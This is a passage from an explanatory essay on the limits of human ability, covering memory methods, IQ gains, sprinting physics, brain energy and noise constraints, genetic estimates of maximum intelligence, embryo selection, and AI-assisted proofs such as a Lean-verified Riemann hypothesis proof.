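Wiederhold's analysis suggests that visual processing time could limit how fast someone can memorise a deck. Mullen turns each pair of cards into one image, which makes 26 images per deck. Visual processing takes about 0.2 seconds per image, or 5.2 seconds in total, and Mullen estimates that he spends about 9 of his 11.89 seconds reading the cards. A competitor who turned three cards into each image would need only 18 images and 3.6 seconds, but would have to learn 132,600 images in advance, compared with 2,652 for pairs. The limit therefore depends on the method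 as well as the brain, as in Faloon's case.

### When the average moves

Whole populations can improve too. In 1987 James Flynn reported that average IQs in 14 countries had risen 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test, which hides the rise, so anyone comparing editions has to allow for the rise, as Ruf does for the Stanford-Binet.

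In some countries the rise has since reversed. Norwegian conscripts' scores rose for men born from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, then fell for those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that brothers born in different years showed the same rise and fall. Changes in which families had the most children therefore cannot explain the pattern, and the cause must be something in how people live or learn.

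If everyone gained 15 points, one person in 44 could reach a score that one in 741 used to reach, and the expected highest score in the world would also rise by 15 points. Adding two billion people would raise that highest score by about half a point. The first calculation assumes that top scorers gained as much as average scorers, which is uncertain. The gains were also much larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so people may have improved more at a particular kind of question than at thinking in general. Even so, nobody can calculate a permanent human maximum from a distribution of scores that has moved this far within a lifetime.

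### Late developers

Today's top performers may not be the best that the same population could produce, because schools and academies often choose whom to train based on their performance as children. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 leading adults in science, music, sport and chess, and found that the best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. In sport, 82 per cent of international juniors never reached the same level as adults, and 72 per cent of international adults had not reached it as juniors.

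Güllich and colleagues summarise this as almost 90 per cent different, meaning that almost 90 per cent of the people in either group were not in both. By this measure, two lists of ten with five names in common would be 67 per cent different. They also report that the top 1 per cent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different. But the second group is five times as large, so the figure would be 80 per cent even if all those children became top earners. Early success is still a strong sign of promise. International juniors were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach international level as adults.

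Chess players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. This comparison involves only 24 players, but similar patterns appear in larger groups. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes, and Nobel laureates had worked in more fields than winners of national prizes.

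Güllich and colleagues suggest that broad early experience may help people find the field that suits them or learn better later. Selection could also produce part of the pattern, because practice is limited by the hours in a day, while talent may include rare extremes. Many people just below the top would then have got there through exceptional amounts of practice, and those at the very top through exceptional talent and a more ordinary amount of practice. On either explanation, an academy that admits only the most advanced twelve-year-olds will turn away some people who could have become the best adults.

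## Physical limits on muscles and brains

Steve Faloon got around the limits of his short-term memory, but he did it with an ordinary human brain. All human thinking depends on neurons, just as all sprinting depends on muscle. Physiologists know fairly precisely what stops a sprinter from going faster. They also know several reasons why a better brain would have drawbacks, but nobody has been able to use them to calculate how well a person could ever reason.

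### Pushing hard in a tenth of a second

A sprinter can push against the ground only while a foot is touching it. Over a whole step, the upward push must average out to the runner's weight, or the runner would rise or sink. Someone whose feet touch the ground half the time therefore has to push with twice their weight during each contact. Meanwhile the body moves forward by a distance called the contact length. *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs* gives the resulting formula:

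speed = (average force ÷ body weight) × contact length × steps per second

A runner with an average force of 2.08 times body weight, a contact length of one metre and 4.5 steps a second moves at 9.4 metres per second. Runners can do little to change the contact length. *‘Whip from the hip’* explains that the leg sweeps through roughly the same angle in everyone, so the contact length is about equal to the length of the leg. A faster runner must therefore cover that distance in less time. At his top speed of nearly 28 miles per hour, or 12.5 metres per second, Usain Bolt would have 0.08 seconds to push over a contact length of one metre.

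In *The biological limits to running speed are imposed from the ground up*, Weyand, Sandell and colleagues (2010) tested whether strength or time limits running speed. Seven athletic people ran forwards, ran backwards and hopped on one leg on a treadmill that measured the force of each footfall. The speed increased until they could no longer keep pace.

At top speed, the hoppers pushed with an average force of 2.71 times their body weight, compared with 2.08 times in forward running. Their peak force was also higher, at 4.20 times body weight compared with 3.62. So their legs were strong enough to push much harder than they did when running. But a hopping foot stayed on the ground for 0.160 seconds, and a running foot for only 0.108. Contact times in forward and backward running differed by an average of 0.006 seconds, although the legs move very differently. Weyand and colleagues concluded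 that runners reach top speed when they no longer have enough time to apply the force they need.

*Human running speed of 35-40 mph may be biologically possible* (2010), a press release about the study, suggests that people might one day run that fast. The formula shows roughly where these speeds come from. If Bolt pushed 30 per cent harder, as the hoppers did, and kept the same contact length and step rate, he would run at about 36 miles per hour. But his foot would then be on the ground for only 0.06 seconds, and producing more force in less time would take faster muscle fibres than any known sprinter has. The statistical limit of 9.56 seconds for the 100 metres leaves much less room for improvement because it describes the kind of people who compete now.

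Prosthetic legs have not removed the limit on running speed. The fastest treadmill speed for a runner with two prosthetic legs is 11.4 metres per second, slightly below the 11.72 metres per second reached by the fastest runner tested on biological legs. At 10 metres per second, the two kinds of runner differ by less than 8 per cent in force, contact length and step rate.

### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body consumes at rest. Much of that energy goes to sending signals. Levy and Calvert (2021) found that, in the human cortex, carrying signals between neurons uses 35 times more energy than the calculations inside them.

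The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, estimate that it can sustain an average of about five impulses per second for each neuron in a rat's cortex and fewer than one in a human's. A brain can save energy by having many neurons but firing only a few at once. If 5 neurons out of 100 fire, there are about 75 million possible patterns, which is 26 bits of information, or 5.2 bits per impulse. If 50 fire, the patterns carry 96 bits, but only 1.9 per impulse. Idle neurons also use energy, so having too many is wasteful too. Laughlin and Sejnowski report estimates that the best balance is for between 1 and 16 per cent of neurons to be active at any moment.

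A brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), so someone stuck on a proof is unlikely to be short of energy. The energy limit matters more for what kind of brain can grow, since extra neurons and faster firing use energy day and night.

### Why neurons cannot shrink much further

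Smaller neurons would save energy and space, and signals would travel shorter distances, but noise limits how small neurons can be. A neuron produces an impulse by opening ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane, and heat makes these open and close at random. The errors average out across the thousands of channels in a large neuron, but each accidental opening has a greater effect in a small neuron because it has fewer channels.

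Reliability also takes a lot of energy. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling it takes four times as many channels, four times the current and four times the energy.

In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated axons, the fibres that carry impulses from one neuron to another. An axon 0.2 micrometres wide produced about one false impulse a second, and real impulses arrived at slightly irregular times. After 2 millimetres, each impulse carried 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false impulses became so frequent that the axon was useless. Axons between neighbouring neurons in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres, so they could evolve to be at most about three times thinner.

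The cell body also has a minimum size. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* finds that simulated compartments less than 2 micrometres across fire by accident up to 30 times a second. They also have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power those impulses.

### Thick wires, slow wires and big brains

Thicker axons carry impulses faster, but doubling an axon's width adds only about 40 per cent to its speed while doubling the energy it uses, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. The wider axon also takes up four times the volume, which pushes neurons further apart and lengthens the paths of other signals. Axons and dendrites, the branches that receive signals, fill about 60 per cent of the brain's grey matter. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe an analysis in which this share gives the shortest local delays, because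 thinner axons and dendrites would carry signals more slowly and thicker ones would make them travel further.

Larger brains need disproportionately more long-distance wiring, or white matter. Across 59 mammal species, white matter grows as the 1.23 power of grey matter, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white by about 2.3. In humans, white matter makes up 44 per cent of the cortex. If humans followed the same rule, doubling their grey matter would raise that share to 48 per cent. This modest increase does not suggest that human brains are close to becoming unworkable.

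Evolution has avoided some of these drawbacks before. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates neurons hardly grow with brain size, so primate brains hold many more of them. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person, whose brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. Simon Laughlin, who worked on the estimates of energy and noise, told Scientific American that he doubts there is a hard limit on brain function. He expects diminishing returns instead.

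### Heads and hips

The traditional explanation for why human heads are no bigger is that babies have to fit through their mothers' pelvises. Walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis and intelligence favoured a large head, so humans evolved a compromise that makes birth dangerous.

Researchers now dispute this. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that birth comes when the mother can no longer supply the growing fetus with enough energy, whatever the width of her pelvis. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues measured people walking and running and found that those with wider hips used no more energy. Others have since defended a form of the older view, suggesting that a wider birth canal would not support the organs above it well enough.

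The mother's pelvis can limit adult brain size only loosely, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size and most of the growth comes after birth. Caesarean sections have also made it possible to deliver babies whose heads would not fit through the pelvis. Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since a cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's and cows are no more intelligent.

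### Ten bits a second

People also seem to make deliberate choices very slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. By comparison, a single eye takes in about 1.6 billion bits per second.

A simple example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. A random letter would carry almost 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key because this doesn't affect the text.

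Finger speed is not the main limit on how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. In 2023, Tommy Cherry studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second, before making any moves.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
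| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing lamp | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates vary tenfold, so 10 bits per second is a typical value rather than a precise limit. Zheng and Meister consider the figure for speech too high because it counts some information that a listener could have predicted. A rate can also depend heavily on method. Competitors for the card record have become more than nine times as fast since 1993, without any change in the human brain.

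Several critics think the estimate leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, though he accepted the result for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, measured ten times a second. But this overcounts the information because it treats each position as independent of the previous one, when an elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier.

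Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements come from people acting through their bodies. The measurements therefore cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that is never expressed in behaviour. Nobody has measured such a stream, so its size is unknown.

A shortage of neurons does not easily explain the slow rate. One neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions with only 2,000 neurons. Much of the puzzle is why people follow one train of thought at a time. A chess player who could examine a hundred lines of play at once would have an enormous advantage, yet even grandmasters examine them one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to choose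 only one path.

The brain's storage seems less likely to run out. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would collect about 4 gigabytes. The connections in a brain could in principle hold around 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much.

Even if 10 bits per second is a firm limit, it limits speed, which is only part of intelligence. A fast typist can copy a 3,000-character proof in five minutes, but a mathematician may have needed years to find it. The bit rate is the same for a brilliant proof and a worthless one of equal length, so we can infer little from it about how good the best human ideas could be.

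### The price of more attention and memory

In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues reported that mice engineered to make more of one brain receptor had better memories. If such a small change helps, why had it not already evolved? Some psychologists answer that more attention or memory usually makes something else worse, and that evolution has already produced a reasonable balance.

Attention is the clearest example, because there is a best time to give up on a task. Suppose someone is picking berries and needs five minutes to walk between bushes. The share of a bush picked after t minutes is 1 − e^(−0.6t), so the picking slows as the bush empties. The picker should leave when the current rate falls to the average rate for the whole trip, walking included:

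F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T)

Here F(t) is the amount picked, F′(t) is the current rate and T is the walking time. With these numbers, the best time to leave is after 2.9 minutes. Leaving after one minute reduces the total harvest by 28 per cent, and staying for ten by 36 per cent. A drug that improved concentration would help a picker who leaves too early and harm one who already leaves at the right time.

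Experiments with drugs fit this pattern. In 2005 Delia Randall and colleagues found that modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher ones. Martha Farah and colleagues reported in 2009 that amphetamine helped people who were poor at a word-association puzzle and made good solvers worse. Such results can come partly from luck, because people who score badly once tend to do better next time with or without a drug, and people who score well tend to do worse.

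An unusually good memory can have drawbacks too. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they changed with every expression. He apparently stored so much detail that he had trouble picking out what stayed the same. Ordinary people with a large working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, are also more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they are ignoring.

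These examples show that one mental ability can interfere with another, but they do not show that high intelligence is harmful overall. In the four long-term studies described earlier, greater ability rarely went with worse education, work, health or social life. If greater ability usually caused serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared in those studies.

### What evolution could have missed

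Evolution favours traits that leave the most surviving descendants. Someone who spends twenty years on a theorem may have no more children than anyone else, so a brain well adapted for reproduction need not be the best possible brain for mathematics. Similarly, Zheng and Meister argue that a speed of 10 bits per second was enough for our ancestors because they lived where threats and opportunities changed slowly.

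In their 2009 essay *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this reply into a test, which requires anyone who proposes an improvement to the human body or mind to explain why evolution has not already made it. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, people may want something that does not increase reproduction, or evolution may have been unable to reach the improvement by small, useful steps. Without such an answer, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

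People today could easily feed a brain that used more energy. The brain's twenty watts come to about 410 kilocalories a day, which was a lot when food was scarce, but a brain that used half as much again would now need only about two extra bananas a day. Modern surgery might also allow a larger head at birth. Axons still cannot be much thinner, because heat disturbs ion channels as much as it did in the Stone Age. Much thinner axons would have to use something other than ion channels, and evolution has had to keep working with the parts it already had.

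The test undermines the claim that evolution has had so long to improve people that they must already be near the maximum. But an improvement that passes the test may still be impossible in practice. Nobody knows how to give an adult more cortical neurons, and the mechanisms that limit firing might fail if a drug pushed them too far.

### From neurons to reasoning

A sprinter's speed follows from three quantities that can be measured on a treadmill, so researchers can calculate how much a 10 per cent change in one of them would change the speed. Neuroscientists have no such formula for reasoning and do not even agree on how much a brain computes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and states that the question has "no canonical answer", because the figure depends on which events in a neuron count as operations.

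Most of the evidence linking brains to test scores is correlational. Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found in 2009 that people with higher IQs had shorter paths between areas of the brain. In a study of 29 people, Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. Both results fit the idea that the brain's wiring affects test scores, but they don't show how well someone would reason if their paths were as short as anatomy allows.

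People can also get around a mental limit, as Faloon did, more easily than a mechanical one. A mathematician can write down an intermediate result and return to it next week, but a sprinter can't save force from one step to use in another.

Muscles might also influence how fast the brain works. Jiang reports that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their electrical rhythms stayed at much the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the frequencies changed little because the muscles that brains control contract at similar speeds in all mammals. If so, the molecules that limit a sprinter's speed may also have influenced how fast people think, although this is still speculation.

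### Machines with other sizes and speeds

A machine does not have to fit inside a skull or run on a brain's 20 watts. The Frontier supercomputer uses 21 megawatts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, or about as much power as a million brains. That makes it far less energy-efficient than a brain at many tasks, but its owners can buy more electricity.

Machines do not need to be compact either. *Optoelectronic intelligence* describes a design for an artificial cortex of 10 billion neurons that communicate by light. It would be two metres on each side and, on cautious assumptions, would use about 10 megawatts. Its neurons would be much larger than biological ones, but light travels more than a million times as fast as a nerve impulse, which more than makes up for the extra distance.

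Computer chips also face a trade-off between noise and energy. When transistors shrink to about 10 nanometres, a single stray atom can change how they behave. Engineers can change the material or the design, or add more chips, so the sizes at which neurons become unreliable do not apply to chips. A program can also act much faster than 10 bits per second. Organisers of StarCraft tournaments between people and programs have had to limit the programs to a rate of action that a human player can sustain.

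## Genetic estimates of the possible human range

Neuroscientists cannot yet calculate how well the best possible human brain would reason. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, has tried to estimate it from DNA instead. His *Nautilus* essay "Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming" argues that an ideal combination of the DNA variants people already carry could produce someone with an IQ of more than 1,000. If he is even roughly right, the most intelligent people so far have been far below the human limit.

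### Ten thousand coin flips

Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and that each has a favourable and an unfavourable version. Suppose also that both versions are equally common, and that all the effects are the same size and add up. A person's genes are like 10,000 coin flips, and the average person has 5,000 favourable versions. The SD of the number of heads in N fair flips is √N/2, which is 50 for 10,000 flips. So someone with 5,050 favourable versions would be 1 SD above average, and someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 SD above, with an IQ of 1,600.

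For any number of variants, the maximum is √N SD above average. With only 100 variants it would be 10 SD.

The chance of one person getting all 10,000 favourable versions is about 1 in 10^3010, and only around 10^11 people have ever lived. The most intelligent of them should be about 6.8 SD above average, with some 5,340 favourable versions. In this model, the likely maximum is therefore only a small fraction as far above average as the possible maximum, and billions more births would hardly raise the likely one. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann at about 6 SD above average, and thinks some possible genomes would produce a person as far above von Neumann as he was above an ordinary person.

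The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), Hsu describes comparing the DNA of pairs of people from a sample of several thousand. The number of DNA differences rose by about 40 for each SD of difference in ability. If the rarer version at each place makes up 10 to 20 per cent of copies, that implies roughly 10,000 variants. But any two people differed at about 261,000 of the places tested, and the random error left after averaging was 50 to 100 differences, more than the 40 he was trying to detect. Hsu treats the result mainly as an upper bound. The evidence for a lower bound is better. By 2014 nobody had found a common variant that changed IQ by even one point, so there must be thousands of variants that affect intelligence.

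### Rare harmful mutations

The 100 SD estimate also depends on the assumption that both versions are equally common. Natural selection tends to remove harmful versions, which should make them rarer, and there was some sign of this in Hsu's data. Pairs of people who were both above average had fewer DNA differences than pairs who were both below average.

If a share p of the versions is harmful, the average person has Np of them, with an SD of √(Np(1 − p)). Someone with none is then √(Np/(1 − p)) SD above average. With 10,000 variants, this gives:

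| Share of versions that are harmful | Number in the average person | Advantage of a person with none | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 SD | 1 in 10^3010 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 50 SD | 1 in 10^969 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 33 SD | 1 in 10^458 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 SD | 1 in 10^44 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 SD | 1 in 22,000 |

Hsu assumed a share of 10 to 20 per cent when he estimated the number of variants, so his own figures imply a maximum of 33 to 50 SD. That calculation assumes genes are the only reason people differ. In twin studies, genes account for about half of the differences in general cognitive ability, which would reduce the maximum to about 24 to 35 SD, still far beyond anyone who has lived.

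If very rare mutations caused all the differences between people (the bottom row), however, about 360,000 people alive today would already have none of them, and nobody could be born with better genes unless new favourable variants appeared. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard of rocket cars, some of them with broken fuel tanks. The fastest car may be the one with nothing broken. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have the same design as everyone else with fewer faults. Repairing the faults in other people would then raise the average without raising the maximum much.

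Very rare mutations cannot explain all the genetic differences in intelligence, because scores built largely from common variants predict some of the differences between siblings. But the more of the variation rare mutations explain, the closer the most intelligent living people are to the genetic limit.

### Maize, chickens and racehorses

Breeders have shown that selection can take a trait far beyond its original range. In the longest experiment, begun in the late nineteenth century, they have bred maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations. The gap between the two lines is now about 32 times the original SD, and the high-oil line's oil content is still rising. Hsu's later Nautilus essay on athletes describes this as a shift of 30 SD, but the gap combines the rise in one line with the fall in the other, so the high-oil line has shifted by less than that.

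Breeding has also more than quadrupled the size of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, since 1957. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, and Hsu thinks no wild hen ever laid that often. Breeding can do this because each generation starts with the best animals of the last one and reshuffles their genes. Without it, the same combination of genes would have to arise by chance in a single step.

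Racehorses are a counterexample, because the winning speeds that Mark Denny studied had levelled off by the 1970s even though breeders kept selecting for speed. PBS's *The upper boundary of human potential* quotes the journalist Alex Hutchinson, who compares human athletes with racing horses and dogs and expects diminishing returns in mature sports.

Part of the difference may come from how people breed horses. A horse generation lasts about ten years, so there have been only about five since the 1970s. Thoroughbreds also descend from a small founding stock, and breeders want horses that win, not necessarily ones that run fast times. But speed may also be harder to improve than oil content. A maize plant only has to store more oil, while a faster horse needs bones, tendons, heart and lungs that can all cope with the extra speed. Reasoning also depends on many parts working together, so racehorses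 may be a better guide to intelligence than maize is.

### A man nine metres tall

Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence, so height can be used to test the model. One SD of male height is about 3 inches, so a man 100 SD above average would be 25 feet taller than average, or about 31 feet (9.4 metres) tall. Even at 33 SD he would be 14 feet tall. The tallest man on record was just under 9 feet and had serious trouble walking. Long before a man had every variant for tallness, the variants' effects would have to stop being additive or his body would fail.

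Within the normal range, adding up the effects of genetic variants predicts traits well. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yield by summing the effects of thousands of variants. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a study of British twins by Yujing Lin and colleagues at King's College London, tested for a curve in the relation between genetic scores and cognitive ability and found none.

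But Hsu himself explains in his paper why interactions between genes could be strong and still hard to detect. If two variants each occur in 10 per cent of people, only 1 per cent have both, so most of the differences between people come from variants acting separately. Nobody has ever tested a genome with every favourable variant.

Even a very slight curve would matter at that distance. Suppose that a genetic advantage of x SD in Hsu's model raises ability by x − x²/100. Someone at 3 SD would lose only 0.09 SD to the curve, and researchers could not detect that loss in a sample of about 2,200 people like the twin study's. Yet the maximum gain would be 25 SD, at x = 50, and a person with all 10,000 favourable versions, where x = 100, would have only average ability.

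Some variants also affect more than one trait. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) warns that choosing embryos for intelligence might accidentally raise the risk of psychiatric illness. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) found no evidence of substantial harmful side effects among people with high genetic scores for cognitive ability, but these people were all within the normal range. Side effects can become serious when selection goes much further. Broiler chickens bred for fast growth, for example, are prone to lameness and heart failure. A greatly altered brain might need more energy or space than the body could provide.

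The IQ figure of 1,000 is also questionable because IQ is only a ranking, and Hsu himself doubts that the scale means anything at that level. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (Freethought Blogs, 2016) objects that nobody knows what such a score would mean, and mocks the idea that genes are knobs to turn up to the maximum.

These objections weaken the figure of 100 SD much more than they weaken the claim that someone could be more intelligent than everyone who has lived so far. That would take an advantage of only about 7 SD, which is much closer to the range where adding up the effects of variants is known to work. Some combination of existing variants could quite plausibly produce such a person.

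### Is sprinting really near its limit?

Hsu makes the same argument about athletes. He thinks people have been searching for rare genetic combinations through competitive sport for less than a century, and that nobody, including Usain Bolt, has come close to having all the favourable variants. The South China Morning Post contrasts this view with a researcher's claim that Bolt came within 0.1 seconds of the fastest possible time.

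The statistical limit of 9.56 seconds and Hsu's claim could both be right, because the limit applies to the kind of people who compete now, whose genes came together by chance, while Hsu is asking about someone whose genes were chosen. He accepts that "debilitating higher-order effects", such as too much muscle or too powerful a heart, might rule out having every favourable variant at once, but is almost certain that healthy people could still outdo any past athlete.

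Bolt is not strong evidence for this. Hsu describes him as almost half a second faster than the best of the previous generation, but Bolt's record was only 0.21 seconds faster than Maurice Greene's. Sprinters with better genes would still have less than a tenth of a second to push against the ground at each step. A sprinter with chosen genes might well run faster than 9.58 seconds, but the coin-flip model cannot show by how much.

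### Predicting which sibling will score higher

To choose or edit genes for intelligence, people would first need to know how each genetic variant affects it. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people. They then add up the estimated effects of one person's variants to get a polygenic score.

These scores can seem more accurate than they are. As Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains, people with similar DNA often live in the same regions and in similar social circumstances, so some apparent genetic effects are really effects of where and how people live. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem, because they grow up in the same family and each inherits a random mix of their parents' variants.

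In the King's College London study, polygenic scores had a correlation of 0.30 with cognitive ability among unrelated adults, but only 0.15 between twins in the same family. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores explained about 9 per cent of the differences in ability between unrelated people and 2 per cent of those between twins.

Newer scores appear to do much better. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports a within-family correlation of about 0.45, from 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. That would explain 20 per cent of the differences. The correlation is corrected for the imprecision of short cognitive tests, and is about 0.36 uncorrected. The score is part of a commercial product, and its makers have not published exactly how they built it.

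Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo tests, says its latest score explains 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Both results rely heavily on the same short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay to have their embryos scored. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the benefit depends on how much the embryos differ genetically and how accurately the score predicts differences within a family. Polygenic scores vary about 0.71 times as much among siblings as in the population, so the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

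15 × 0.71 × within-family correlation × expected best of n

The best of five embryos should be 1.16 SD above their average, and the best of ten 1.54 SD.

| Basis | Within-family correlation | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London twins | 0.15 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Nucleus | 0.44 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction* | 0.45 | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |
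| Perfect score, if genes explain half of all differences | 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

A 2019 study estimated the gain at about 2.5 points for five embryos and 3 for ten. In 2014 Hsu, who later co-founded an embryo-testing company, forecast a gain of 15 points or more from choosing among ten. By this formula, a 15-point gain would require a perfectly accurate genetic score and a trait for which genes explain about 84 per cent of the differences between people.

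The 14-point difference that Nucleus advertises is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Turley (2021) argues that the best embryo should be compared with one picked at random, since that is what parents would have had without the test. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in a report that this kind of screening is not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025).

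Even if Nucleus is right, the gain would be only 7 points, less than half an SD. In the coin-flip model, that is about 23 of the 5,000 favourable versions that an average person lacks. Choosing from more embryos would not help much, because the expected best rises slowly as their number grows. With the same score, the best of a million embryos would be only about 22 points above average.

Maize breeders got much further by selecting in every generation, but a hundred human generations would take about 2,500 years. Gene editing could in principle be faster, but it would require knowing which variants cause the differences in intelligence. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers that tend to be inherited along with the causal ones. Editing would also require changing thousands of causal variants in one embryo without damaging anything else.

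Current work is far from that. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is testing ways to correct disease-causing mutations in stem cells from donated embryos. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. Jonathan Anomaly, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Herasight, thinks editing many places in the genome at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*.

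## What AI has done in mathematics and research

AI systems offer a way to test whether greater intelligence would solve problems that have defeated the best people, which nobody can yet test by editing embryos. Chess and Go programs showed that people play well below the task ceiling, but games have fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, whereas mathematicians have to decide for themselves which ideas are worth trying. Many very able people have also tried and failed to solve the open problems in mathematics. Since September 2026, people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing ones, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

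### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, but in no obvious pattern. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many primes lie below any number. For a million, his method gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If they do, the error in Gauss's estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Mathematicians failed to prove Riemann's proposal for 167 years.

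On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it for about six weeks with the company's model, Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right part of number theory to try them in. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One concerned an older argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression equals zero at the same point,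 and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million.

Alpöge's guidance probably mattered. Quanta Magazine judges in *Transformation* that this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, needed an expert to guide it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee simply told an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, although it improved a result about how many of the zeros lie on the line.

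The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The code could still have proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean community also checked that the final statement was the right one. The community confirmed the proof within a day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

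### Hadwiger's covering problem

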